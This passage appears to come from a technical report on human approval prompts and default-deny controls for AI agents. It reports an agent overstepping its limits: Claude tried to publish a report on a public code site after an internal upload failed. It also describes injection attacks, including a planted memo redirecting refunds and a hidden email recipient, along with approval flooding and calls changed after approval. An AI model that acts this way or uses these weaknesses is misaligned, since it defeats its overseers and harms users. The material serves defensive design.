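Kodathala and colleagues propose two conditions for a useful approval. A compromised agent must not be able to produce the approval, and it must cover exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into a chat fails the first condition if the agent can write to the same chat. The second condition comes from European payment rules, under which the code a customer enters for an online payment works only for a specific amount and payee.

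Suppose a planted memo has redirected the refund agent, which now proposes to send $80 to account 9051. The agent describes this as "Refunding Ruth Adler's duplicate charge." If the prompt shows only that sentence, the worker has every reason to approve it, and the attacker gets the money. A gateway can instead build the prompt from the call itself:

```
Send $80.00 to account acct-9051
First payment to this account
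Memo: Refund of duplicate charge
Valid for 10 minutes, for one payment

Agent's explanation (not verified):
Refunding Ruth Adler's duplicate charge.
```

The worker may not know Adler's account number, so the gateway should also look up the account holder's name in the company's own records.

The approval must then stay attached to this call. The gateway stores the call and computes its hash *h*, and the approval records *h* along with an expiry time *T*. A call *c* may run at time *t* only if

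H(*c*) = *h* ∧ *t* < *T* ∧ the approval is unused.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, ASU, that works this way. The user's phone signs the hash, and ASU runs the stored call. If the agent resubmits the call with a different account, nothing runs. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF and not a standard, has a similar design and also lets a policy require several approvers. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) describes a customer-support agent whose approvals also name the employee, the task and the support ticket, so an approval for one customer's ticket can't release an email about another's.

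In Agenra, the engine by Shivakumar and colleagues, an approval counts as used even if the tool fails. This suits payments, because a payment that ended in an error may still have gone through, and asking the worker again is better than paying twice.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how the display affects approval, using 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the user wanted a report emailed to a manager, and the agent added a hidden second recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's own description, and all 15 refused it when they saw a card built from the call. Across all attacks, the card raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment shows what information each display contains but not how often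 a busy worker would notice it.

Existing software often does not meet these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and libraries for building agents. They could measure whether a call could change between approval and execution in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them it could.

The information needed to judge an action may not be in the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, so even an exact description can leave it out. If the agent proposes Adler's $80 refund a second time, the card is accurate, but only a list of earlier refunds would reveal the mistake. Shell commands are worse because their text often hides their effects. Of the 290 incident reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. A report of observed effects, like CAPER's,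 would be more useful to a person than the command.

### How carefully people read

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Most proposed commands are harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in a hundred deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%.

Anthropic therefore tested attention directly. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 89%.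 Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If both had needed to agree before a command ran, the testers would have added only six blocks to the classifier's 937.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the command even early on.

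The study has several limits. Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Each saw only one planted command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different testers rather than tracking the same people as they tire. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about calls whose danger depends on what the user wanted, where a person knows more than a classifier does. Anthropic reports no false-block rate from the study.

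Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and sessions weren't randomly assigned to modes, so the two groups may have involved different work.

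People did much better in Yan's independent study of a simulated assistant. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions approved 40% of those that went beyond the task. The conditions were easier because there were few prompts, each described its action in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions deserved scrutiny, so careful reading was often useful. Some participants may also have wanted the actions they approved. In this group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the trip.

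Participants who first wrote their own rules approved 67% of the excessive actions that they had to decide on under those rules. Yan concludes that "ask" is "not a neutral compromise" between allowing and refusing, because it postpones the decision. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that the prompts work.

People also switch prompts off when they get too many. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

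### Which decisions are worth a person's time

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited budget and argues that asking about more actions can be less safe. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose a person catches 5% of dangerous calls when asked about every call, and 17% of the dangerous calls they see when asked rarely. If the few calls they see include 70% of the dangerous ones, they catch 0.7 × 17%, or about 12%, of all dangerous calls. Asking rarely catches more as long as the selection includes more than 5/17, or about 29%, of the dangerous calls. The person misses most dangerous calls either way, so an approval prompt shouldn't be the only protection against a dangerous command.

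An attacker can also use up the budget deliberately. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, flooding a modeled approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with ASU's exact cards. None of the seven existing mechanisms they could test for this limited the number of requests within a run. A gateway can cap open requests, merge duplicates and stop accepting requests after repeated refusals.

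People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those plan rejections probably concerned the approach rather than safety, but they suggest that users had read the plans. Users are also well placed to judge whether a plan describes the work they wanted.

However, a plan isn't a list of permitted calls, so a rule, a judge or the user still has to catch any later call that departs from an approved plan. When users approve a plan in Claude Code, they also choose whether the work continues in auto mode or with manual approval of each edit.

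An agent should ask the user when only the user can supply the answer, such as whose files a cleanup should cover, or when a mistake would do serious and permanent harm. Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Stevens makes a similar distinction for the support agent. A reply without customer data can go out once an employee approves it, while a reply with account data stays a draft that the employee has to send. For the refund agent, a company might require a prompt for the first payment to a new account and for large refunds, but never for reading the payment records.

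Who answers the prompt also matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, adding deliberate friction, and separating the person who approves an output from anyone who benefits from it. For example, a worker with a queue of refunds to clear has a reason to approve quickly, so a colleague could approve the large ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes interfaces that also let the person correct a call's arguments before approving it. The corrected call should then go back through the rules, because the person may have made a mistake, such as mistyping an account number.

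Many prompts let users save their answer. In Codex, according to OpenAI, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. The second choice creates a temporary allow rule, and users often give little thought to how much it covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines, so a system shouldn't treat them as standing permission. Yan's suggestion avoids this problem by having the system propose a rule after several approvals for the same recipient. The rule covers only that recipient, and the user decides whether to adopt it.

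Experienced users may also supervise in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often. Interrupting works for a coding task going in the wrong direction, but it comes too late for a payment that has already been made.

### What the agent does next

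The agent receives a refusal as the result of its tool call, usually with a reason. When Codex's reviewer refuses an action, OpenAI also instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it must stop and ask the user.

A good explanation of the refusal helps the agent find that alternative. CAPER's message names the boundary that the command crossed, without quoting any secret values. In Wu and colleagues' example of the deployment tool that overwrote a source file, the agent copied the files to their destination itself after the refusal, which completed the task without the damage. The message should still include only what the agent needs because, as *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) explains, a refusal can itself reveal information, such as the existence of a protected record.

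False blocks are tolerable because the agent can continue after a block. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 checked calls has a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. If every block ended the session, more than half of such sessions would fail needlessly. An agent that can replan usually needs one retry after a false block.

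Agents don't always recover from a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of refusals. In their illustrative count of seven refusals, the agent continued by a safer route after four and asked the user after three. Recovery rates vary widely by task. Sapien's agents recovered within one retry from 84% of refusals on one benchmark and 31% on another. Replanning can't help if the refused call is the only way to do the job.

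After a refusal, the agent may give up, repeat the call or look for another route to the same result, so how well a refusal works depends on the checks on the other routes. An ordinary failure can also lead an agent to look for another route. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

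Fallback limits apply when an agent keeps attempting actions that are refused. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Codex stops work on the current request after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Each tool needs the second limit because an agent that alternates refused and permitted actions would never reach three refusals in a row.

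False blocks aren't independent when an agent keeps trying variants of one action, so three in a row are less rare than a rate of 0.4% implies. Reaching the limit usually means that the agent is retrying a specific action that the judge keeps refusing. Referring that action to a person makes sense if the person sees the refused calls and the reasons. If the harness just returns to ordinary prompts, it passes the most doubtful calls to people who approve 97% of what they see.

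Codex lets a user overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only one retry of the exact action that was refused. The reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

### Introducing default deny without stopping work

Turning on default deny for an agent already in use will probably break something on the first day, because nobody remembers every call the agent makes. Starting with logging is safer. AgentCore's logging mode and Foundry's audit mode record what the rules would have refused while the work continues. Microsoft's *Agent control specification runtime governance* describes an open standard with a "warn" verdict alongside allow, deny and escalate, which could serve a similar purpose for a single rule.

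If the team turns every logged call into an allow rule, it permanently allows any overeager action the agent took during the trial, so someone has to compare the calls with the agent's job. The trial may also miss rare tasks, such as closing the accounts at the end of the year.

The team can then enforce the rules in stages, starting with tools that move money or send data out, where failing to block a bad call would do the most harm. For the refund agent, the team could enforce the rules for `send_money` first and leave those for `list_transactions` in logging mode. A new agent doesn't need a logging period. In Roy and Narang's walkthrough, one of them blocked all outbound traffic from the start, allowed the addresses the task needed, and inspected the agent's other requests.

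They emphasize seeing a forbidden request actually fail. A log entry that reads "deny" isn't enough, because the engine may still be in logging mode. The team should check the payment account as well as the log. With test accounts, the refund agent's checks might be:

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a different result |
|---|---|---|
| `send_money`, $1 to an unlisted account | no payment | the rule is too broad, or the engine is only logging |
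| The same payment from a script | no payment | a route bypasses the gateway |
| Any payment while the engine is switched off | no payment | the system fails open |
| An approved payment with the account changed afterwards | no payment | the approval doesn't cover the arguments |
| An $80 refund to a listed customer | payment arrives | a rule is too narrow |

The last test matters because an engine that refuses everything passes the other four. The team should repeat all five whenever the rules or tools change.

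Rules also grow broader over time, since each interruption gives someone a reason to add an exception. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users with their own allow rules for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. OpenAI advises studying past reviews before changing a policy, and allowing a precise command such as `cargo test` instead of everything that begins with `python`. If routine actions keep reaching the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to cover them, for example by adding one folder where the agent may write. During regular reviews, the team can use the log to replace each broad rule with rules for the specific calls people needed, and delete rules that no legitimate call has used.
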